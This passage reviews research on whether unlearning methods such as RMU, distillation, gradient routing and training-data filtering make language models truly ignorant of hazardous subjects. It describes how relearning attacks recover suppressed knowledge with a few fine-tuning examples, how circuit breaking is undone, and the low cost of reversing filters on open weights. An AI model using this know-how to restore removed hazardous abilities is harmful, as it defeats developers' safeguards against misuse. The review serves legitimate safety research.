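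Fine-tuning tended to produce shortcuts of this sort, added steps that Jain and colleagues call *wrappers*. A simple probe could still recover the old answer from the fine-tuned network. Removing a few weights or neurons restored the old behaviour, as did a few steps of training on the original task. The researchers found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

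Jain and colleagues' wrappers were often in a few places in the later layers, whereas the changes in GPT-2 were spread across the whole network. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for drifting from the original model may explain the difference. In both studies the old ability survived. But the counting task made it easy to reuse an old ability, and Jain and colleagues conclude only that fine-tuning "rarely" alters underlying abilities. Their result is a good reason to expect knowledge to survive safety training, but this still has to be tested in each case.

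### What unlearning rewards

Ordinary safety training causes little forgetting, as expected, because it isn't designed to. Unlearning methods are designed to make a model forget. A developer supplies a *forget set* of text from the domain to be forgotten and a *retain set* of text that the model should still handle well. One simple method trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. Another trains it to assign equal probability to every possible next token on the forget set.

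*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) sorts twelve unlearning methods into three families. One family trains the model to reject questions about the domain it is meant to forget, so some of what researchers call unlearning is closer to refusal training.

One of the most widely used methods, *representation misdirection for unlearning* or RMU, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In an early version of the method, training pushed the model's activations towards those of a novice in the subject. RMU pushes them towards a random point instead. It minimises

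*L* = ‖*h*(forget) − *c·u*‖² + α‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* stands for the activations at a chosen layer, *h*₀ for the original model's activations on the same text, *u* for a random direction fixed at the start, *c* for the target's distance along *u*, and α for the weight given to the retain set.

Suppose each token has only two activations, the target is (−3, 5), and a token in a virology paper produces (4, 1). The penalty is the squared distance between them, 49 + 16 = 65. If training moves the token to (−2, 5), the penalty falls to 1. A token in an article about cricket that drifts from (1, 2) to (1, 4) adds a penalty of 4α. Training therefore disrupts the model's processing of virology while preserving its processing of cricket.

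Neither term measures whether the parameters still store any virology. A model can score perfectly by becoming incoherent whenever the subject comes up, and this is roughly what happens. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU lowers the model's confidence in each next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. An RMU model asked about a virus is more likely to produce nonsense than to refuse.

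Test scores suggested that the early version of the method made Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, forget. Its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although it did much worse on introductory virology and computer security. Probes at every layer did little better than guessing, and *The WMDP Benchmark* took this as a sign that the method did more than hide the information.

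However, a probe reads activations, and RMU scrambles them, so knowledge could remain in the parameters without a probe being able to find it. In the blog post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai describe the method as flooding the network with "junk" when a hazardous subject comes up. When they removed the junk, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered a significant part of its hazardous knowledge, but not all. RMU seems to work mainly by disrupting the model's activations, with some deeper effect that removing the junk does not undo.

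### Relearning cost

The dictionary editor's test gives only a yes or a no, but retraining can show how much a model has forgotten. Researchers train the model on a little related material and measure how much of the missing knowledge returns, and how soon. The amount of training this takes is called the *relearning cost*. If a small amount of training restores much more than the new material could have taught, the model still had the rest of that knowledge.

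Very little training can restore a model's knowledge after RMU. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on five examples from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4%. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that loosely related public text, such as medical articles, could "jog" an unlearned model's memory.

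How long a model takes to relearn a fact means little by itself, since any model eventually learns a fact that its training includes. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore used facts that a model could not infer from one another. For instance, knowing the year a treaty was signed hardly helps a model infer the year of an unrelated earthquake. They made a model unlearn a set of such facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Since the retraining did not include the test facts, any that the model recovered must have been in its parameters already.

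They also defined removal strictly. After unlearning, a model's parameters should share no information, in the mathematical sense, with the removed answer. Suppose a model has learned and then unlearned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, and the model had learned and unlearned that instead, its parameters should not differ in any predictable way. Otherwise, they still hold some trace of the answer.

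Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: RMU, training the model to predict the forget set badly, and training it on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge and a version of the weapons questions with overlapping items removed. Deeb and Roger presented the facts as ordinary sentences during unlearning and as multiple-choice questions during retraining and testing, so the model could not answer correctly by remembering a format.

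Deeb and Roger divided the retrained model's accuracy on the test facts by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, this *recovery rate* was at least 88% with all three methods. Guessing inflates the rate a little. If the original model scored 65%, a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of 38%. But a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 57%, so most of the knowledge had survived.

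On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that it ruined the model's other abilities, cutting accuracy on the retain set to 25%. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

The results differed for facts the model had learned only in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. RMU still left most of this knowledge recoverable, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, compared with at least 25% from guessing alone. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to unlearn. They tried only one such set of facts, but the result suggests that tests on newly taught facts make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

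### Could the test be teaching the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that relearning tests may add knowledge as well as reveal it. They took a set of questions about fictional authors, created after Phi-1.5 was released, and fine-tuned the model on the questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about them, so the questions must contain patterns that help a model guess. Relearning also took fewer examples when they had the same format as the unlearning data, so the number needed depends partly on something unrelated to the model's knowledge.

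Deeb and Roger had partly anticipated this. When they retrained a model that had never learned the invented birth years, it scored only 31.2% on the test questions, so it could learn little from the format. They could not run the same check on historical dates because they had no copy of Llama 3 trained without any history, and some of the recovery there may come from practice. But five examples could hardly teach a model the answers to some 1,300 biology questions, so for RMU, at least, suppression is a much better explanation than teaching.

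A model may fail to relearn material for reasons other than having forgotten it, so difficulty relearning is evidence of forgetting only if the model still works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 after various attempts at unlearning. The RMU version regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions. Some versions regained very little, but they could no longer do much else either.

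Deeb and Roger's test can also miss suppressed knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, recovering some facts would not bring back the others. A low recovery rate is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high rate is that it survived. The test also does not suit skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts.

Work from 2026 mostly supports the conclusion that standard methods leave knowledge in the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examined a model that had unlearned facts about invented authors. The model seldom gave an author's name when asked, but when the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer without the name, it completed the sentence correctly about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mainly disrupted the form of the sentence. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026)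 attributes RMU's weakness to changing activations mostly along their dominant directions, where later training easily reverses the change. It proposes a version that changes activations along the minor directions.

### Copying a model into a fresh network

If the problem is that the old parameters survive, a developer might start again with new ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by showing why changing a model's outputs is not enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until their predictions were almost indistinguishable.

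When they trained both the English-only model and its imitator on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster. It had retained knowledge of Korean while behaving almost exactly like a model that had none. They also trained a third network, which started from random parameters, to imitate the English-only model in the same way. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. All three networks gave nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, so no test of their answers could have told them apart. The difference appeared in how quickly they learned Korean.

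This suggested *distillation* as a remedy. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. A teacher that has been through unlearning may still have the knowledge, but the student learns only from its outputs, which contain almost nothing from the forget domain. Students learned Korean much more slowly than their teachers relearned it, and a second experiment found the same for multiplication and division. Some students were nearly as slow as models that had never seen the material.

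Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise that takes less. They damaged the unlearned model by shrinking its parameters and adding random noise, then repaired it by distillation. More damage made the model relearn more slowly, but the repair took more computation. At the highest level of damage, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation.

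The compromise worked less well on a more realistic task. With the weapons questions and a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, it slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but they have not shown that the method would do better at full scale.

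### Keeping knowledge in removable parts

Another approach prepares for removal before the model learns anything. *Gradient routing* controls which parameters each piece of training text can change. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside a small part of each layer in a 254-million-parameter model for biology. Wikipedia articles on biology could change only that part. While training on some of the other articles, they switched the biology part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the biology part's parameters to zero.

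They then counted how many steps of training on biology each model needed to match one that had learned biology normally. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, while the model with its biology part removed needed 350, the same as a model trained without biology or the neighbouring sciences. The gap is consistent with RMU leaving most of the knowledge in place and the removal taking away nearly all of it.

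Labelling errors are a concern because some articles about other subjects will always contain biology. In a second experiment, with stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so that it could change any part of the network. After they removed the Spanish part, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on less than 1% of that unlabelled text. Once the labelled examples had established a part of the network for Spanish, the unlabelled ones mostly changed that same part.

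The method slowed general learning by about 5%, and Shilov and colleagues warn that their models were far too small to test for dangerous abilities directly. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) later scaled a related method to 5 billion parameters. They add several small modules to a model, each for a subject such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics, and switch off the ones a user should not have. Across the sizes they tested, the results were close to those from training a separate model on filtered data, and the method resisted retraining better than unlearning did. However, they allowed only about half a million tokens of retraining, and they expect that far more retraining would bring back part of any missing subject.

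Von Wright's distinction between preventing an act and disabling the agent helps clarify what is ignorant when a model's virology module is switched off. A copy without the module is disabled, and no request will get virology out of it. A company that keeps the whole model and switches the module off for some users has only prevented those users from reaching the knowledge, and anyone who obtained the complete model would have all of it.

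### Suppressed without being declined

An RMU model does not fit well into either main category. It still holds much of the information, so it isn't ignorant. It technically counts as inhibited, but "declining" is a poor description of answering a question about viruses with gibberish. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether refusal was suppressing the knowledge in models unlearned by six methods. Only one had a clear refusal direction of the kind found in chat models. In the others, something else was suppressing the answers.

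The closest human parallel is Jackson's patients, who could swear when annoyed but not when asked to. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* similarly reports that suppressing a single internal feature of Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but not from understanding it.

Researchers call knowledge *suppressed* if it remains in a model's parameters but ordinary requests do not bring it out, even though the model is not refusing to give it. One could object that this term adds a third category to what is really a scale. The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* divides the scale into three levels: knowledge that is missing only from the outputs, knowledge that is also weaker inside the model, and knowledge that is gone.

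Suppression is a matter of degree, but the term is still useful because suppression protects against some people and not others. Someone who can only send questions to a model on a company's server may find suppressed knowledge almost as hard to reach as knowledge the model never had, but someone who can train the model further may recover it with only a few examples. A developer who describes a suppressed model as ignorant will therefore badly underestimate what people who can train it could get from it.

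Distinguishing suppression from ignorance requires comparing the unlearned model with a similar model that never learned the subject. If the unlearned model learns the subject much faster, its knowledge was suppressed. This was true of the RMU model, which needed 50 steps, while a model trained without biology needed 350. If both models learn at the same rate and still work normally, there is little reason to say that the unlearned model still knows the subject.

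## Can leaving text out of training make a model ignorant?

Models that never learned a subject serve as a baseline in unlearning experiments, but a developer can also build one as a safeguard. Refusal training and most unlearning leave knowledge in the model, so anyone who gets past either may recover it intact. A model that never learned how to make a weapon cannot explain how to make one, even if its refusals fail. EleutherAI adds that suppressing knowledge can plausibly work only when people use a model through an interface its developer monitors.

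The practical difficulty is keeping a subject out of a corpus that is far too large for anyone to read.

### Searching the corpus

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep biology related to weapons out of the training data, using fairly harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous ones. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents in the field, then searched the whole training corpus for those terms. This quick search let through any document with fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents.

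Many of the others were probably harmless, since a newspaper report on a hospital outbreak could easily contain two of the terms. The researchers therefore added a second step, a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and from everything else. It ran only on documents the keyword search had flagged, so it needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

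The strictest filter removed every document the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. This came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text. A weaker filter applied the classifier to the final-stage documents and removed 4.96% of them, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the keyword search caught there. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

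They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models trained on filtered text went through a little of it twice, to get as much training as the unfiltered one.

### What the filtered models could not answer

Testing for ignorance was difficult because a model could score well on the biology questions without knowing much biology. The questions came from the WMDP benchmark, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%, so it might have reached that score while knowing very little. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

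On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces. Some of the filtered models' remaining score probably came from guessing well between options, since it disappeared when there were no options to compare. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

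When both kinds of model were fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, the circuit-broken models soon began answering the hazardous questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Circuit breaking had therefore only suppressed the knowledge, whereas the filtered models seem to have largely lacked it.

EleutherAI also retrained the models on the hazardous documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best post-training safeguards. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Because this retraining teaches the subject, the test measures how long a filtered model takes to learn it.

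The researchers also tried to teach false biology by adding documents with deliberately wrong facts to the final training stage. They expected this to lower the scores, but it often raised the scores of filtered models. EleutherAI suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this by filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

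A drop of 2.9 points is hard to call ignorance. But the unfiltered model already knew little of what the test covered, so the experiment shows little about how filtering would affect a model that knew a lot. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining.

Their comparison of six classifiers is more informative. Because they had no labelled documents, they tested the classifiers on synthetic ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given a written definition of harm, did best. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller classifier and tried having the large model check the documents it flagged. This two-step filter slightly raised the hazardous score instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. A developer who judges a filter only by its accuracy on synthetic documents could therefore choose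 a bad one, and would find out only after training a model.

### Removing words instead of documents

A model can learn a subject from fragments. GPT-2 learned some basic French from short French passages in a few of its English training documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such a passage or discard the whole document that contains it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to make the models bad at medicine but good at biology. For instance, they could remove a mention of salmonella from an article about growing vegetables in water and keep everything else.

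To label the tokens, they ran a sparse autoencoder on a sample of text and picked out features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of them, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus. The classifier used the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

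Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. *Loss masking* keeps the medical words in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them. With models of 521 million parameters, token filtering could make a model as bad at medical text as document filtering did, while doing less harm to its performance on biology.

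When trained on the filtered text, the largest models (1.8 billion parameters) scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their written answers were often fluent nonsense. One model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is that removing tokens slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. To calculate this *compute slowdown*, they measured the filtered model's *loss* on medical text, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text. They then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, and divided the computation the filtered model had used by that amount.

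Suppose unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 4.00 with 1 unit of computation, 3.60 with 10 units, 3.24 with 100 and 2.92 with 1,000. If a filtered model uses 1,000 units and reaches a loss of 3.60, it has learned as much medicine as an unfiltered model would with 10 units. Its slowdown is 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100, which means that 99% of its computation in effect taught it no medicine.

Slowdowns can be very large because each further improvement in loss takes much more computation. On the same invented curve, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss of about 3.41, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss of about 4.37. The second slowdown is more than 200 times larger, but the gap from the unfiltered model's loss of 2.92 is only about three times as wide. So a 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that a model knows one seven-thousandth as much medicine, or that teaching it medicine later would take 7,000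 times as long.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones with more training, so the gap between them widened. This is encouraging for developers, who need safeguards that work on large models.

### Teaching the missing subject later

Filtering training data takes away an ability but may leave what von Wright called the capacity to acquire it. Its protection against someone who can retrain the model depends on how quickly the model learns the missing subject.

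Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to reach that point as a model unlearned with RMU. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. The advantage in retraining was therefore much smaller than the very large slowdown in pretraining.

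Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, independently repeated the comparison with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. To catch up after document filtering, their largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. After token filtering, it needed 230,000.

This figure is much smaller than EleutherAI's 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which it might achieve partly by learning the papers' vocabulary and style. EleutherAI tested whether models could answer questions, and its models were larger and had far more pretraining. Predicting the next word of a medical paper is also very different from practising medicine. Still, the small figure is a reason not to call filtered models durably ignorant without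 specifying what they would have to relearn.

Glarou and Jaggi then tried to reduce the model's capacity to learn medicine as well. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to catch up, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone, and its loss on general text hardly changed. The added steps therefore made the model slower to learn medicine, beyond the ignorance that filtering produces. The advantage was smaller on tests of medical questions, and by the end of retraining this model did about as well on them as one with token filtering.

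Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They left viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data. The models, especially the larger ones, became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, while prediction of other proteins barely changed. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and cost about $80 in computing for the largest model.

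Filtering is much more durable than unlearning, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing EleutherAI's safeguard would also cost less than $100 in computing, assuming someone already had suitable text.

### What else goes missing

A filter sometimes removes useful text and sometimes leaves in text that teaches the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford studied the effect of these mistakes by randomly changing some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, which removes more medical text but also more harmless text. Large models can learn much of the harmless material from what remains, but heavier filtering still made the models worse at everything.

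Filtering a subject out of the training data also weakens the model in other subjects, especially neighbouring ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering aimed at medicine raised the loss on answers to medical questions by 1.27 and on answers to biology questions by 0.44. Token filtering raised them by 3.04 and 1.01. With both methods, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine. This does not refute Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering is more precise, because the two filters in this comparison were not equally effective against medicine. It does suggest that developers who want a model to be more ignorant of one subject should expect it to get worse at neighbouring subjects too.

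EleutherAI found little such damage, but it left virology and medical genetics out of its test of harmless biology because they overlapped with the hazardous questions. Those are the subjects where a student or doctor would be most likely to notice a gap.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that the overlap is unavoidable, since dangerous and legitimate knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causes. It proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a special marker before each one. The model then keeps the useful knowledge but also learns the hazardous knowledge, so its safety depends on how it behaves. The argument is strongest for skills used in both science and weapons development. It is weaker against removing a narrow set of facts that few legitimate users want, if a filter can find them.

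Classifiers may also miss text that teaches a skill without mentioning it, because the ones in these studies identify text *about* a subject. Rathi and Radford would prefer to remove whatever most improves an unwanted ability, and suggest tracing each ability back to the training examples that influenced it.

The largest language models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens, at least 18 times as many as EleutherAI used. If a filter left only one hazardous token in every 100,000 tokens of such a corpus, about 100 million hazardous tokens would remain, a third of the number EleutherAI used to retrain its models. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, which would reverse the trend they found. Their own results and those on proteins suggest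 otherwise, but neither set of results covers models near the frontier.

### What developers disclose

Developers commonly filter their training data, but their latest documents give few details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company filtered its training data, partly to reduce personal information. The card's section on training data does not name any dangerous subject.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU AI Act, says that the company filtered the training text "for quality and safety". To remove illegal material, OpenAI may use keyword rules, classifiers and *hash-matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The summary does not say how much text OpenAI removed or how the filtering affected the model.

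Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its methods of cleaning and filtering data in the June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5*, but doesn't say in that passage what the classifiers look for. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and plan to add filters for individual harms later.

OpenAI's clearest statement about filtering is in the August 2025 model card for *gpt-oss*, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The company reports that it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. OpenAI does not give the amount removed in its description of the pretraining data.

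This reticence may be partly commercial. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), EleutherAI's Stella Biderman calls AI companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributes this to competition and the risk of copyright claims. She thinks they could easily filter data this way, but that outsiders can't know whether they do.

Anthropic and OpenAI evidently rely on preventing misuse of the knowledge that their most capable models have. Anthropic offers the same network to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to everyone as Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards would have little purpose if filtering had already made the network ignorant of both subjects. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse because GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability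 that the company calls Critical.

### Why public weights strengthen the case

That is a reasonable choice for a company that runs a model on its own servers. The company can check requests and replies, block users, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can also decide who gets dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing text.

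Ignorance could still be useful in a closed model, since checks on requests and replies sometimes fail. Developers may also need to argue formally that a model poses an acceptable risk. EleutherAI points out that filtering training data could help them argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, an argument that does not depend on the model refusing every time.

Developers of an *open-weight* model such as gpt-oss have far fewer alternatives to filtering. Users can switch off any checks that come with the model and retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies, so any remaining protection has to be in the parameters. This probably helps explain why developers of open biological models usually choose filtering. Evo 2, which learns from DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open was trained without many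 viral proteins.

Someone who can download a model can also teach it what it lacks, so the protection from filtering depends on what material that person already has. EleutherAI thinks finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than getting enough computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, although they cover only proxies for dangerous knowledge, and a collection of dangerous material would probably require more expertise. A filtered model is therefore a poor source of dangerous knowledge for a novice without such a collection. Filtering protects much less against an expert who has one, though that expert also needs the model less.

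## Can a model work out what was left out?

The filtered models in EleutherAI's experiments could not answer detailed questions about hazardous biology, but they were small and were trained on far less text than leading models. A sceptic might say that a model trained on a large enough share of human writing will learn about almost anything people write about, whatever a filter removes. The remaining documents might contain traces of the missing knowledge, the model might infer it from related facts, or a user or search tool might supply it later.

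### Traces in the remaining text

A model can learn about something harmful from text that prohibits it, much as a child can learn that a forbidden word exists without ever hearing it. If her mother tells her that there is a cruel word for the family next door and that nobody in their house says it, the child knows whom the word is about and that it hurts, but she still doesn't know the word. Similarly, a treaty that bans a weapon names it, and a news report of an attack describes how it hurt people. A filter that removes only instructions leaves these documents in the corpus, while one strict enough to catch them all would also remove a good deal of law, journalism and history.

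Such traces matter more for some kinds of content than for others. A dictionary entry for a slur gives the word, its meaning and a warning that it is offensive, so a model that learns the entry knows enough to use the slur. A treaty on chemical weapons, by contrast, doesn't explain how to make them. EleutherAI's keyword search would have let through a news story that mentioned one dangerous germ in passing, so the filtered models may have learned roughly what a biological weapon is and still scored close to chance on detailed questions.

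A model can sometimes learn more than a rough idea of a subject from fragments. GPT-2 learned basic French from scraps such as one quoted by Rathi and Radford, in which a writer says in English that he isn't the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is no imbecile. But a language is unusually easy to learn from fragments, because nearly all of them share the same grammar and common words. Unrelated facts, such as the dates of treaties, don't build on one another in this way.

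In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, their largest model needed 13 times as much retraining text as an RMU model to catch up after training with blanks in place of medical words. When it could read those words during training but never had to predict them, it needed only about 3 times as much. The model therefore seems to have learned a considerable amount just from reading the words.

Models trained only on old text also pick up traces of later events. Levine and colleagues list likely sources, such as misdated modern documents and old books with later introductions or footnotes. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, one version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three of his New Deal laws, but dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935, two years too late. The finished model also knew of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some leaks are harder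 to notice because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a model's correct answer about an event before its cutoff may come from a later account.

When no trace of a concept remains in the training data, a model can rarely recover it from the name alone. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. It explained artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. The Chinese term means roughly "man-made intelligence", so the model may have based its answer on the characters. Its answers were grammatical but completely wrong. Grigorian and Yaghoobian's Victorian model made a similar error when it described a computer as a diseased lung.

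A model can therefore lack a broad concept, but these models lack one because their training text largely left out the modern world. A developer can't leave out that much text to keep a model ignorant of biological weapons and still have a model that understands the news.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

Even if a filter removed every sentence that stated a dangerous fact, other documents, such as descriptions of ordinary laboratory practice, might still contain indirect evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine such evidence during training. They call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning* because the evidence is in the training data, not in the question.

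In a well-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between named cities and cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. That fits Paris, but also every other point on a large circle around Sydney. Distances to a few more cities narrow the possibilities to one place. The researchers used only named cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single example would reveal the answer, and added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

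They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any distances or letting it reason in writing. Across ten fine-tuned models and five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer multiple-choice questions about local food, giving the right dish an average probability of 57% even when the wrong dishes came from neighbouring countries.

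The researchers also tested a model that had not trained on the examples by putting up to 200 of them into its prompt instead, and this model essentially failed. So the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the cities during training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prompted model, because the researchers chose tasks that would show inference during training and did not allow written reasoning, which might have helped it.

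In other tasks, models trained on inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write down the function, even one as specific as adding 883, but they struggled with more complicated formulas. Models trained on single coin flips learned the coin's bias. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so a small group of examples was not enough to identify the bias. By comparing the probabilities a model gave to the two biases, the researchers could tell which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases, although the models were not very accurate in absolute terms.

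In these tasks, the model already had background knowledge that a data filter might remove. It knew about Paris, including its location and food, and only had to work out that City 50337 was Paris. If a filter had removed everything about Paris, the model could have used the distances to find a location in northern France, but not the city's name or food. The coin's bias was new to the model, but the model already understood what a biased coin is. This kind of inference is therefore most worrying when a model knows all the parts of a dangerous idea and the filter has removed only the sentences that connect them.

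The training data was also unusually helpful, with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all on the same narrow task. Clues in a real corpus would be scattered among irrelevant documents, though Treutlein and colleagues think the greater variety might help. They thought models of the time were unlikely to infer anything relevant to safety this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both are far behind the models of 2026, so their judgement is little reassurance now.

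Later work extends the finding to other kinds of information. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on examples of a behaviour can describe it when asked. It also cites evidence that models rely more on sources their training data has shown to be reliable, even if no document labels them as reliable.

Historical models offer a harder test because everything after their cutoff is missing. Researchers can compare the models' answers with what people went on to discover. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether these models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

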